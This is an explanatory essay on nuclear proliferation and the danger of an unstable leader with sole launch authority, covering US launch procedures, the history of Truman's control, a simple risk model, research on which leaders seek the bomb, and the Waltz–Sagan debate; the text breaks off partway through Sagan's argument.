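# Nuclear proliferation and the danger of an unstable leader: the argument, the historical cases and the proposed safeguards

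## How can one person order a nuclear strike?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. In several of the nine, one person can order a nuclear strike. This is the basis of one argument against proliferation, that each new arsenal puts another leader in charge of nuclear weapons, and sooner or later one of those leaders may be unstable, impaired or reckless enough to use them. Judging the argument requires knowing what such an order involves, because other people have to carry it out.

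Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Sole authority means that one person has that power and needs nobody else's consent.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the think tank Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the world had roughly 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, where armed forces could use them. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

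| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

Some of these figures are rough. Most of the nine governments publish almost nothing, so *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) bases its estimates on observations of each state's forces and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the state has probably made. Estimates differ slightly even for Russia. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is closer.

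These margins hardly affect the danger from a single leader, because sixty warheads are enough for a catastrophe. Readiness matters more. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. In the same release, Matt Korda pointed to a drift towards authoritarianism in some nuclear-armed states and warned that nobody can now assume that leaders in such systems will get accurate data or act rationally in a nuclear crisis.

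### Deterrence and the always/never dilemma

Governments say the main purpose of nuclear weapons is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. First use, by contrast, means using nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them. China officially promises not to do this, while the United States has never made such a promise.

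A threat of retaliation deters only if the weapons would still work after the enemy's first strike. That depends on command and control, meaning the people, rules and equipment that carry, check and execute a launch order. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Peter Feaver (2017), a political scientist at Duke University, described to the US Senate an always/never dilemma in command and control. The weapons must always work when someone with authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise.

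An adversary that believes a well-planned first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike early in any crisis, so the United States spends enormous sums on communications that could survive an attack. A single detonation that nobody ordered could also start a war. To reduce that risk, engineers build sensors into each warhead that prevent a nuclear explosion unless the weapon has gone through the exact spin, gravity and change of altitude of a real attack.

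The dilemma is that making nuclear weapons more certain to fire when needed can also make mistaken or unauthorized use more likely. A president could give field commanders permission in advance to fire in stated circumstances (predelegation). An enemy would then gain less from decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation, but an officer might fire in confusion or without permission. Tight central control reduces that risk, but the weapons may then fail when they are needed. Feaver doubts that any permanent solution exists, since the right balance shifts with technology and the state of the world.

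### How Truman took the decision for himself

The United States has the best-documented launch system. The president alone decides whether to order a nuclear strike, a rule known as sole authority. Harry Truman started it to stop the atomic bombing of Japan, not to make launches faster.

Truman learned that the bomb project existed only after he became president in April 1945, and he had little to do with the order to use the bomb. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study of American launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how the order was made. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, drafted it, and the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff, George Marshall, approved it in late July. It directed the air force to drop the first bomb once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more "as soon as made ready by the project staff".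 Nobody had to ask the president again before dropping each further bomb. Truman was having lunch aboard a ship when an officer handed him the news of Hiroshima.

In his memoirs Truman insisted that the final decision had been his, but Groves remembered it as a decision not to interfere. The historian Alex Wellerstein goes further, arguing in the Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* that Truman more likely than not took Hiroshima for a military base and did not know in advance about the attack on Nagasaki. This inference about Truman's beliefs would help explain what he did next.

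On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves wrote to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, interprets the reply as Truman's claim to personal control over any further use. Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, his Secretary of Commerce, he said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had also sent an offer of surrender that morning, which likely influenced the timing.

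The new control was improvised. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) describes how Groves and Marshall agreed to hold back the shipment of the third bomb until noon on 13 August. When the deadline came with no word from Japan, Groves could not reach Marshall or the Secretary of War. He still kept the material in the United States, and admitted that he was exceeding his instructions.

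For just over three years, no formal policy recorded the rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to a civilian commission and let the president decide when to transfer any to the armed forces. The act settled custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons, but not who could order their use. According to Wellerstein's (2025) history of Truman and the bomb, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall raised that question in the spring of 1948. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might give the order themselves.

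That July, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin, the military also asked for custody of the bombs. Truman refused, telling his Secretary of Defense that he did not intend to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. His worry was practical as well as constitutional, because the bombs then had no locks and anyone who had one could set it off.

The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, answered Royall in a paper called NSC-30 and adopted its conclusions in September 1948. Paragraph 13 gives the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the Chief Executive "when he considers such decision to be required". The council declined to decide whether or when the country should use the bomb, because it feared that any hint of a limit would reach Moscow and invite the aggression it wanted to prevent. As a result, NSC-30 sets no conditions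 on the president's decision. It contains no test of the president's judgement, no requirement for a second signature and no provision for a president who is ill.

Later presidents kept the rule, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024, but the reasons for it changed. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, defenders of sole authority argued that only one person could decide fast enough. Knight-Boyle rightly emphasizes that a rule Truman adopted to prevent nuclear use is now justified by the need to use nuclear weapons quickly.

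### From the Black Book to the launch keys

Most of the work behind a launch order happens years in advance. Each president issues guidance, or keeps a predecessor's, on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The "Black Book" contains the resulting ready-made strike options. President Jimmy Carter complained that an early version was too dense, so planners cut it down to a list that one military aide later compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also ask for a strike that is not on the list. Planners could put together a small one fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons.

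An officer, usually a major or the naval equivalent, follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football". It weighs about 40 pounds and holds the Black Book and equipment for talking securely to the command centres.

If an enemy launches missiles, satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the military's warning and command centres. Duty officers there judge how likely the attack is to be real. They open an emergency conference call and bring in increasingly senior people, or go straight to the president if the attack looks massive. Ground radars could confirm the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. If the president wants to discuss striking back, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre starts a more formal call, the nuclear decision conference. Advisers can join both calls if they can be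 reached. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

To give the order, the president picks an option and reads the command centre a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code only confirms that the speaker is the president and cannot launch weapons, though people often speak of the president's "nuclear codes". The centre then turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take one minute.

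The launch crews open their safes and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 American land-based missiles. At the set time the officers turn their keys together, and each crew's turn counts as a vote. Two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still fly if the other three crews refused. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews receive the order. On a submarine, four people have to take part, and the missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

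These checks test only whether the order is genuine. The crews could hardly judge whether it is sensible, since they have almost no information about why it was given. The president's advisers can object to the order but cannot block it. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he belonged to the "chain of communication" and not to the chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's concurrence, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

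### Who wakes whom

The order described so far follows a warning of attack, but a president can also order a strike without one. Duke Today (2017) reported that Feaver told the senators a president might decide to use nuclear weapons either when the military wakes up the president or when the president wakes up the military.

When the military alerts the president to a possible attack, the main danger is a mistake. The warning is never quite certain and time is short, so even a calm, sensible president could misjudge it, and an unstable one would presumably do worse. Still, the crisis has an outside cause that other people can examine, and the president can choose to wait. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that enough American forces would survive a first attack to strike back.

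In a case of first use, the president initiates the strike when no missiles are in the air. If the president's judgement has failed, there may be no satellite data or enemy action to check it against. First use therefore matters most to the argument about unstable leaders.

People who have worked inside the system find this case far-fetched in its simplest form. "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it," Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle. When no attack is under way, there is time to talk, and Feaver testified that the president would need many people's cooperation and that their questions would slow the process. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He could not imagine senior officers simply carrying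 out an illegal order, but he granted that it was theoretically possible.

This is somewhat reassuring, but questioning an order does not block it. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes more often than to refusal. It also finds no legal barrier to first use beyond the laws of war. Weaver worried about a president who is "erratic in a war", though not much about one who goes mad on an ordinary day. In wartime there is already a reason to discuss nuclear weapons, and the law permits more. For example, Weaver said that a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

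### Accident, unauthorised use and the unjustified order

Public discussion tends to confuse three dangers. An accident is a detonation or launch that nobody intended, such as when an aircraft drops a bomb by mistake and it explodes. Unauthorised use occurs when someone without launch authority orders or carries out a strike, as Truman feared a lieutenant colonel might. An unjustified order is one that the person with launch authority gives without good reason. The argument about proliferation and unstable leaders concerns unjustified orders.

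Most existing devices address the other two dangers. Sensors in the warhead guard against accidents, while coded locks, sealed cards and paired keys guard against unauthorised use. Knight-Boyle judges these protections strong. They do very little against a president's bad order, because the code that opens the locks comes with the order, whether or not the order is wise. Dumbacher makes the same distinction in the history of reform, where earlier reformers worked on accidents and rogue commanders and current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

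In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Kehler said that the system should enable authorised use and prevent unauthorised, accidental or inadvertent use. He added that an order must also be legal and that senior officers would check this. That requirement leaves the same gap, because an unjustified order that officers accept as legal is still authorised, and the system exists to carry it out. At the same hearing, Senator Ben Cardin said he would like to tell his constituents that something in the system prevents an impulsive and irrational decision to use nuclear weapons, but that he could not.

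## Why would more nuclear-armed states mean more danger from a single leader?

If nothing in a launch system reliably blocks an unjustified order, the danger depends heavily on who holds launch authority. Spelled out, the argument that proliferation adds to this danger runs like this:

1. In some nuclear-armed states, one person can order a strike and nobody has the right to block it.
2. Any leader may be, or may become, unstable, impaired or reckless enough to order a strike without good reason.
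3. The officers and advisers around that leader might fail to stop the order.
4. Each new nuclear-armed state puts another leader, and later that leader's successors, in the same position.

These four premises imply that the chance of an unjustified launch somewhere rises with the number of nuclear-armed states and with time. A new nuclear state that required several people's consent to launch would add less danger than one that gave a single leader sole authority. Few people would deny any of the premises outright, and the main disagreement is about how much risk each new state adds. Someone could accept all four and still think the added risk is tiny, or smaller than the risk of the wars that a new arsenal prevents.

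### From the "fourth country" to the "crazy state"

American officials worried about the number of nuclear powers before they worried much about the people in charge of them. In the mid-1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, but France and China were starting programmes. Officials called the prospect of another country getting the bomb the "Fourth country" problem. The National Security Archive (2005), which publishes declassified documents, dates the first US intelligence estimate on the problem to June 1957. A State Department report from May 1957, posted by the Wilson Center, predicted that France, Sweden and West Germany would have nuclear weapons within ten years. France tested a bomb in 1960, but Sweden and West Germany never built one.

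The "fourth country problem" soon became the "Nth country problem", because any industrial country might be able to build a bomb and the number of possible nuclear states had no obvious limit. *The Nth country problem and arms control* (Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser, 1960) was a technical report written for the National Planning Association, an American research group.

In February 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent President John F. Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, notes that Kennedy gave a figure as high as 25 in a later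 answer. That July, in a televised address on the treaty to ban most nuclear tests, Kennedy linked the number of nuclear states to the character of their governments, asking Americans to imagine the weapons in the hands of countries stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible.

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, developed a theory of irresponsible states in *Crazy States* (1971). Dror's crazy state has very aggressive aims, accepts heavy losses and high risks to achieve them, and places its own values above ordinary morality and international rules. It can still reason well about how to get what it wants. A fanatic with a clear plan is therefore a different problem from a leader who is drunk, confused or panicking. A delay of a few hours might stop the panicking leader but make no difference to the fanatic.

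Past forecasts of the number of nuclear powers were too high. Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls that estimates from the 1960s put the number at 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s, and estimates from the 1970s put it as high as 35 by the end of the 1980s. There are nine today. Of the eight states on McNamara's list, only China, India, Israel and South Africa built weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Analysts also missed real programmes. The National Security Archive's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities* (2012) describes a mistaken US estimate from the mid-1960s that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build a bomb. The technical ability to make nuclear weapons did spread roughly as people feared, but most of the states that gained it never built any. The argument is therefore weak if it depends on the number climbing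 to 25 by itself.

### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the chance that one leader makes an unjustified launch in one year. The chance that this leader gets through the year without one is 1 − *p*. Suppose that there are *N* nuclear-armed states, each with one such leader, and that every leader carries the same risk every year, independently of the others. To get through *T* years safely, the world has to be lucky *N* × *T* times in a row. The chance of at least one unjustified launch is therefore:

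1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

Over 50 years, nine states add up to 450 leader-years. If *p* is 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the chance of getting through all 450 is 0.999^450, which is about 64%. That leaves a risk of 36%. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Nuclear-armed states | Risk over 50 years if *p* = 0.1% | Risk over 50 years if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36% | 4% |
| 15 | 53% | 7% |
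| 25 | 71% | 12% |

Both values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. History narrows it down only a little. Nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for a combined total of about 500 state-years, and no leader has launched a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The chance of such a record would be less than 1% if *p* were 1%, but 61% if *p* were 0.1% and 95% if *p* were 0.01%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high *p*, but it doesn't show which of the two values in the table is closer to the truth.

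The increase in risk looks dramatic in the table partly because the number of states jumps from 9 to 15 and then to 25. Governments usually face a choice about one country at a time. Going from nine states to ten raises the 50-year risk from 36% to 39% if *p* is 0.1%, and by about half a percentage point if *p* is 0.01%.

It also helps to break *p* into three parts and multiply them:

- the chance that a leader is dangerously unstable, impaired or reckless in a given year
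- the chance that such a leader gives an unjustified order that year
- the chance that nothing stops the order

For example, 5% × 4% × 50% comes to 0.1%. These inputs are invented too, but they show which factor each policy would reduce. Screening or removing leaders lowers the chance of having a dangerous one. Keeping crises rare gives a dangerous leader fewer occasions to order a strike. Requiring a second person to approve a strike would lower the chance that the order goes through. If safeguards cut the chance that nothing stops the order from 50% to 5%, *p* would fall to 0.01%. The risk over 50 years with 25 nuclear states would then be 12%, about a third of the risk with nine states and the weaker safeguards. On these numbers, what happens inside each state matters at least as much as how many states there are. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if such safeguards exist and new nuclear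 states would adopt them.

### What the formula leaves out

Leaders' risks are not independent, and *p* varies from year to year. The same person usually holds power for years, so dangerous years tend to cluster. Suppose that one leader in 50 carries a 5% risk every year and the other 49 carry none, so the average annual risk is still 0.1%. If each leader serves for ten years, the 50-year risk for nine states is about 30%, rather than the 36% the formula gives, because the risk is concentrated in a few leaders.

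A war between two nuclear-armed states raises the risk from both leaders at once, and a launch by one might well bring a launch by the other. A new nuclear state can also make existing leaders more dangerous by giving them a new enemy to fear. The number of possible rivalries grows faster than the number of states. Nine states form 36 pairs, 15 form 105 and 25 form 300, though most of these pairs would never be rivals. Cimbala (2017) argues in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that several regional nuclear rivalries could put deterrence under more strain than the contest between two superpowers did.

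A single crisis can also carry more risk than decades of calm. According to *The new nuclear terror* (Stallard, 2026), as Ukrainian troops advanced on Kherson in the autumn of 2022, the CIA reportedly put the chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if the Russian rout continued. A real 50% chance would equal the risk from nearly 700 leader-years at a *p* of 0.1%. The CIA's figure shouldn't go straight into the formula, because it was conditional on the rout continuing. It also concerned a leader made desperate by the prospect of defeat, which is different from an unstable one. Still, it suggests that an average annual risk hides how sharply the danger can rise in a crisis.

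The formula also includes only harm. A nuclear arsenal may deter an invasion that would have killed a great many people, and the calculation should include that benefit. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, argues that nuclear weapons both stabilize and destabilize relations between states, so policymakers have to weigh the two effects even if they know which is stronger. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, the best-known opponents in that debate, disagree about which effect outweighs the other.

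Knopf lists three ways in which both camps think deterrence could fail: a preventive attack on a new arsenal, a force too vulnerable to survive a first strike, and accidental or unauthorised use. The list does not include an unjustified order from the person with launch authority. Both camps generally assume that no state will set out to fight a nuclear war, but the argument about unstable leaders is that this assumption may be wrong.

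### Which leaders seek the bomb?

The calculations so far assume the same *p* for every leader. If the leaders who seek nuclear weapons are more dangerous than average, new nuclear states will add more risk than the table suggests. In the 15-state case, raising *p* from 0.1% to 0.5% for the six newcomers increases the risk over 50 years from 53% to 86%. The argument therefore depends heavily on which leaders seek nuclear weapons, a question political scientists have studied in some detail.

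For years, studies found that democracies and dictatorships pursued nuclear weapons at much the same rate. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that this comparison lumped together very different dictatorships. In a personalist regime, one leader dominates the state and no party, army or cabinet can effectively restrain that person. They measured this with eight questions about each regime, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on the leader's favour. By this measure, Stalin and Mao ran personalist regimes but Khrushchev did not.

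*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), an earlier draft of the article, covers 1946 to 2009. Researchers disagree about which countries had weapons programmes and when, so Way and Weeks ran every test on two sets of dates. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years on one set and 7% on the other, compared with 2.7% and 2.1% for all other regimes. After adjusting for the number of neighbouring states, military and industrial strength, and income, they found that the odds of pursuit were about five to six times as high under personalist rule. They left a country's history of conflict out of the main models because personalist rulers tend to get into more conflicts, and adjusting for those could distort the estimate. The effect remained when they included conflict.

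One weakness is that the headline figures count a slow programme again every year, so a dictator who spends 30 years failing to build a bomb adds 30 years of "pursuit". Way and Weeks therefore also tested which regimes were more likely to start a programme. In the basic model, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. But the data included only 15 to 17 starts, and some versions of the result were not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so this evidence is suggestive and weaker than the headline figures.

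Their explanation is that a personalist ruler fears both foreign intervention and his own generals, who could use a strong army to overthrow him. A bomb in the hands of scientists helps protect him from intervention without making a coup much more likely. Few people around him can object to the cost, either. This reasoning both weakens and strengthens the argument about unstable leaders. A ruler who wants the bomb in order to stay alive has a strong reason not to start a nuclear war. But if nobody in his government can veto a weapons programme, probably nobody can stop a launch order.

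In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) compared 1,322 leaders in power between 1945 and 2000 by whether they had taken part in a rebellion before taking office. They counted anyone who had tried to overthrow a government, from guerrilla commanders to the non-violent Jawaharlal Nehru, as well as Charles de Gaulle, for his fight against the German occupation. They expected former rebels to prize independence, distrust allies' promises and tolerate more risk.

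In Fuhrmann and Horowitz's model, a former rebel had almost a 25% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against about 4% for a leader with no such past. These predictions are for an otherwise typical country with the model's time counters set to zero, which raises both figures. The raw rates are much lower. In the 1980s, for example, former rebels were pursuing the bomb in 8.4% of their years in office and other leaders in 2.2%. The gap remained when the researchers compared leaders within the same country, when they excluded leaders who had come to power through coups or other irregular means, and when they adjusted for personalist rule. In that last test, the effect of personalist rule fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the two studies' findings may partly reflect the same leaders.

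Former rebels and dictators are quite different groups, however. The former rebels who sought the bomb include David Ben-Gurion of Israel and several prime ministers of democratic France. In a later comment on the study's policy implications, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) advised officials to worry more about proliferation when a former rebel rules, but stressed that a rebel past is only one factor among several. They also cite research showing that former rebels start more military disputes. That finding bears more directly on *p* than the desire for a bomb does, though starting a military dispute is very different from launching a nuclear weapon.

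Hymans offers a more psychological account, based on leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. The leaders who wanted the bomb most were what he calls oppositional nationalists, who saw their nation as naturally at odds with an outside enemy and as that enemy's equal or superior. Together these beliefs produce fear and pride, which make the bomb feel necessary. Hymans (2009), in *Conclusion*, reports only five clear cases among dozens of leaders. Pierre Mendès France of France and Atal Behari Vajpayee of India took the crucial decisions for their countries' arsenals. John Gorton, the Australian prime minister, tried to do the same but could not overcome his cabinet.

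All three of those men led democracies, and nothing in the study suggests that any of them was unstable. This research measures how few people can restrain a leader, what the leader did before taking office and how the leader sees the nation, but it does not measure instability. Way and Weeks cite psychological profiles of individual dictators, but the profilers worked from a distance, and the statistics do not test their conclusions. The research gives some reason to think that new nuclear states will more often have leaders who face few checks or accept more risk, but it does not support the 0.5% in the example above or any other number.

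### Wanting a bomb and getting one

The regimes that worry people most are also bad at building bombs. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious weapons projects since the start of the nuclear age. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years on average. If technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have done better, because the science became easier to obtain over time.

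Hymans argues that leaders who rule as a "big man" manage bomb projects badly. A project needs scientists who can make technical decisions and report failures honestly, but these leaders interfere, reward flattery and set officials against each other. China's project succeeded under Mao, which looks like an exception, but Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and shielded its experts from politics. If it had taken a few years longer, the Cultural Revolution might well have wrecked it.

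Libya fits the pattern closely. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, describes the programme in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s. Scientists often did not turn up for work, sand clogged the research reactor's pipes, and a decade of work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium, produced nothing. Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003.

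Iraq is harder to judge, and the two scholars disagree about it. Hymans thinks the Iraqi programme was nowhere near a bomb when the Gulf War ended it in 1991. It had cost about a billion dollars and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Braut-Hegghammer also found infighting and scientists who hid bad news from Saddam Hussein. But she thinks a reorganisation in the late 1980s was starting to work, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Saddam himself chose to invade, so the recklessness that made people fear an Iraqi bomb also helped to prevent one.

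Mismanagement lowers *N* by keeping many personalist rulers from getting nuclear weapons. It also slows the others down, which gives other governments time to act. It does not lower *p* for a ruler who gets the bomb, as North Korea's did. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, summarizes the research similarly: personalist dictators are more likely to seek the bomb and less likely to get it, but can become more dangerous and unrestrained if they succeed.

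Such rulers have also become more common. Personalist regimes grew from 23% of all autocracies in 1988 to 40% in 2010, according to the American think tank CNAS (2021). The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost both power and their lives, which gives other dictators a personal reason to continue theirs.

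### Who might be next?

In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 people in late August 2026, 65% said South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons and 30% were opposed, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). Earlier that month President Donald Trump had suddenly ordered cuts to joint exercises with South Korean forces. People risk nothing by favouring a bomb in a poll, but building one could bring sanctions and endanger the American alliance. Still, Yoon Suk Yeol, then the president, said in January 2023 that South Korea might build its own weapons if the threat from the North grew worse.

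South Korea is a democracy with a strong civil service, so it could probably build a bomb quickly, and it would not stand out as a worry in the research on personalist regimes. Yet in December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which astonished most of the country. The National Assembly voted it down within hours, and he later lost his office. The checks on the president worked, but a nuclear launch can take minutes.

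Iran had been at war with the United States for six months by the end of August 2026. Its government has long denied wanting nuclear weapons, but with conditions. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would change its military doctrine if its existence came under threat. Way and Weeks do not classify Iran as personalist. Braut-Hegghammer, writing well before the war and the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, thought Iran's relatively strong state made it much more likely to succeed than Saudi Arabia.

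Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. The kingdom may gain the right to enrich uranium under a nuclear agreement that the Trump administration sent to Congress in August 2026. Enrichment for power reactors is not a weapons programme, but it would make one quicker to develop. W.J. Hennigan warned in a *New York Times* article, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment, that the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Turkey would probably ask for similar terms.

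In Europe, the debate grew out of doubts about American protection. In March 2025, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the country should seek the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons. He was also discussing French protection with President Emmanuel Macron, who had offered to talk with allies about extending it but insisted that only the French president would decide whether to use French weapons. French protection would therefore not increase the number of people who can order a launch, while a Polish bomb would add one.

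## Would a leader thought irrational be deterred anyway?

Even a leader who alarms everyone might never order a nuclear strike, for fear of retaliation. If that fear restrains nearly all rulers, including those whom outsiders call mad, the yearly chance of an unjustified launch stays very low and a few more nuclear states add little danger. Whether it does depends partly on what "irrational" means. People use the word for at least four different things:

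- pursuing unusual goals in a sensible way, as the rulers of Dror's crazy states do
- willingness to run great risks
- misjudgement under stress, such as mistaking an exercise for an attack
- mental illness or impairment, including the effects of drink, drugs or exhaustion

A small calculation shows how each of these affects deterrence. Suppose that a leader is considering a nuclear strike. With probability *q*, the enemy retaliates and the leader suffers a loss of *L*. Otherwise the strike succeeds and brings a gain of *G*. If the leader waits instead, the expected loss is *W*, which is close to zero in ordinary times but large for someone who expects an invasion. Waiting looks better than striking when:

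*qL* − (1 − *q*)*G* > *W*

Let *G* be 1 and *L* be 100. If *W* is zero, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to make waiting the better choice. If *W* is 50, the chance has to be over 50%. If the leader expects to lose everything anyway, *W* is 100 and no threat of retaliation will work.

A leader with unusual goals puts unusual values on *G* and *L*. Deterrence can still work if the enemy can destroy something the leader cares about, such as the regime itself, but it fails against someone who welcomes destruction. Deterring a leader who enjoys risk takes a higher *q* than deterring a cautious one, though *L* is usually so large that deterrence still holds.

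Stress distorts the leader's estimates of *q* and *W*. Even a sane leader who wrongly believes that an attack is coming may strike first out of fear, so deterrence can fail. The effects of impairment vary the most. Many people with a mental illness weigh costs as well as anyone else, and threats work on them too. But a leader who is too drunk or confused to compare outcomes is not making the calculation, so a bigger threat won't deter them.

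### Waltz: the costs are too plain to misread

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) is the best-known case for expecting deterrence to work on almost any ruler, and it is about as old as the worry over "crazy states". Waltz argued that nuclear weapons would make war less likely if they spread slowly.

Governments have often entered conventional wars because they misjudged the costs. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1853 and 1854 and planned carelessly. Japan in 1941 could hope to beat the United States only if several unlikely events all happened. Leaders could make such mistakes because defeat, if it came, looked distant and bearable. Waltz thought nuclear weapons rule out such mistakes. A ruler does not need a good estimate of the enemy's forces to see that he might lose one city or ten. In the formula, *L* is so large that even a big error in *q* makes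 no difference.

For deterrence to work, rulers only have to be "sensitive to costs", a phrase Waltz took from the strategist Shai Feldman. They don't have to be clever or calm. Waltz's examples were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom people often called irrational. Amin stopped goading Britain once it looked as if British troops might come. In July 1977 Libya and Egypt attacked each other with commandos and aircraft, but Gaddafi kept the fighting limited and let other Arab leaders mediate. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," Waltz wrote. He pointed out that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and asked what government would risk losses on that scale.

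Neither Amin nor Gaddafi had nuclear weapons, so these examples show only that both men backed away from stronger opponents. Amin did not always back away. In October 1978 his army invaded Tanzania, and by the following April Tanzanian troops had driven him from power. A ruler can take such risks even when he very much wants to keep his country.

Waltz also considered governments that might collapse. He could not see why a faction in a power struggle would use nuclear weapons, since it would have no sensible target. If one side in a civil war did fire a warhead at the other, he thought it would be a national tragedy, not an international one. This is a fair argument about escalation, but it does not lessen the harm to people in that country.

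Three decades later, Waltz went further in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, writing that having nuclear weapons "overwhelms the character of the states that possess them", and that such states do not launch major conventional attacks on other countries, however mean and irrational their leaders may seem. Taken literally, that is false, because the United States had invaded Iraq, as the same article mentions, and Russia has since invaded Ukraine. The claim is much more plausible if it covers only attacks by one nuclear state on another.

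### Sagan: states do not think with one mind

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, published his reply to Waltz in 1994 and later revised it as a chapter of his book with Waltz. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan pointed out that Waltz assumes, without testing, that states behave rationally. The assumption is popular because it makes prediction simple.

Sagan's approach comes from the study of large organisations, which rely on routines, tend to accept the first option that is good enough, and look for information mainly where they have looked before. Their departments also compete with one another. A state can therefore do things no single calculating ruler would have chosen, even if everybody in it is trying to be sensible.

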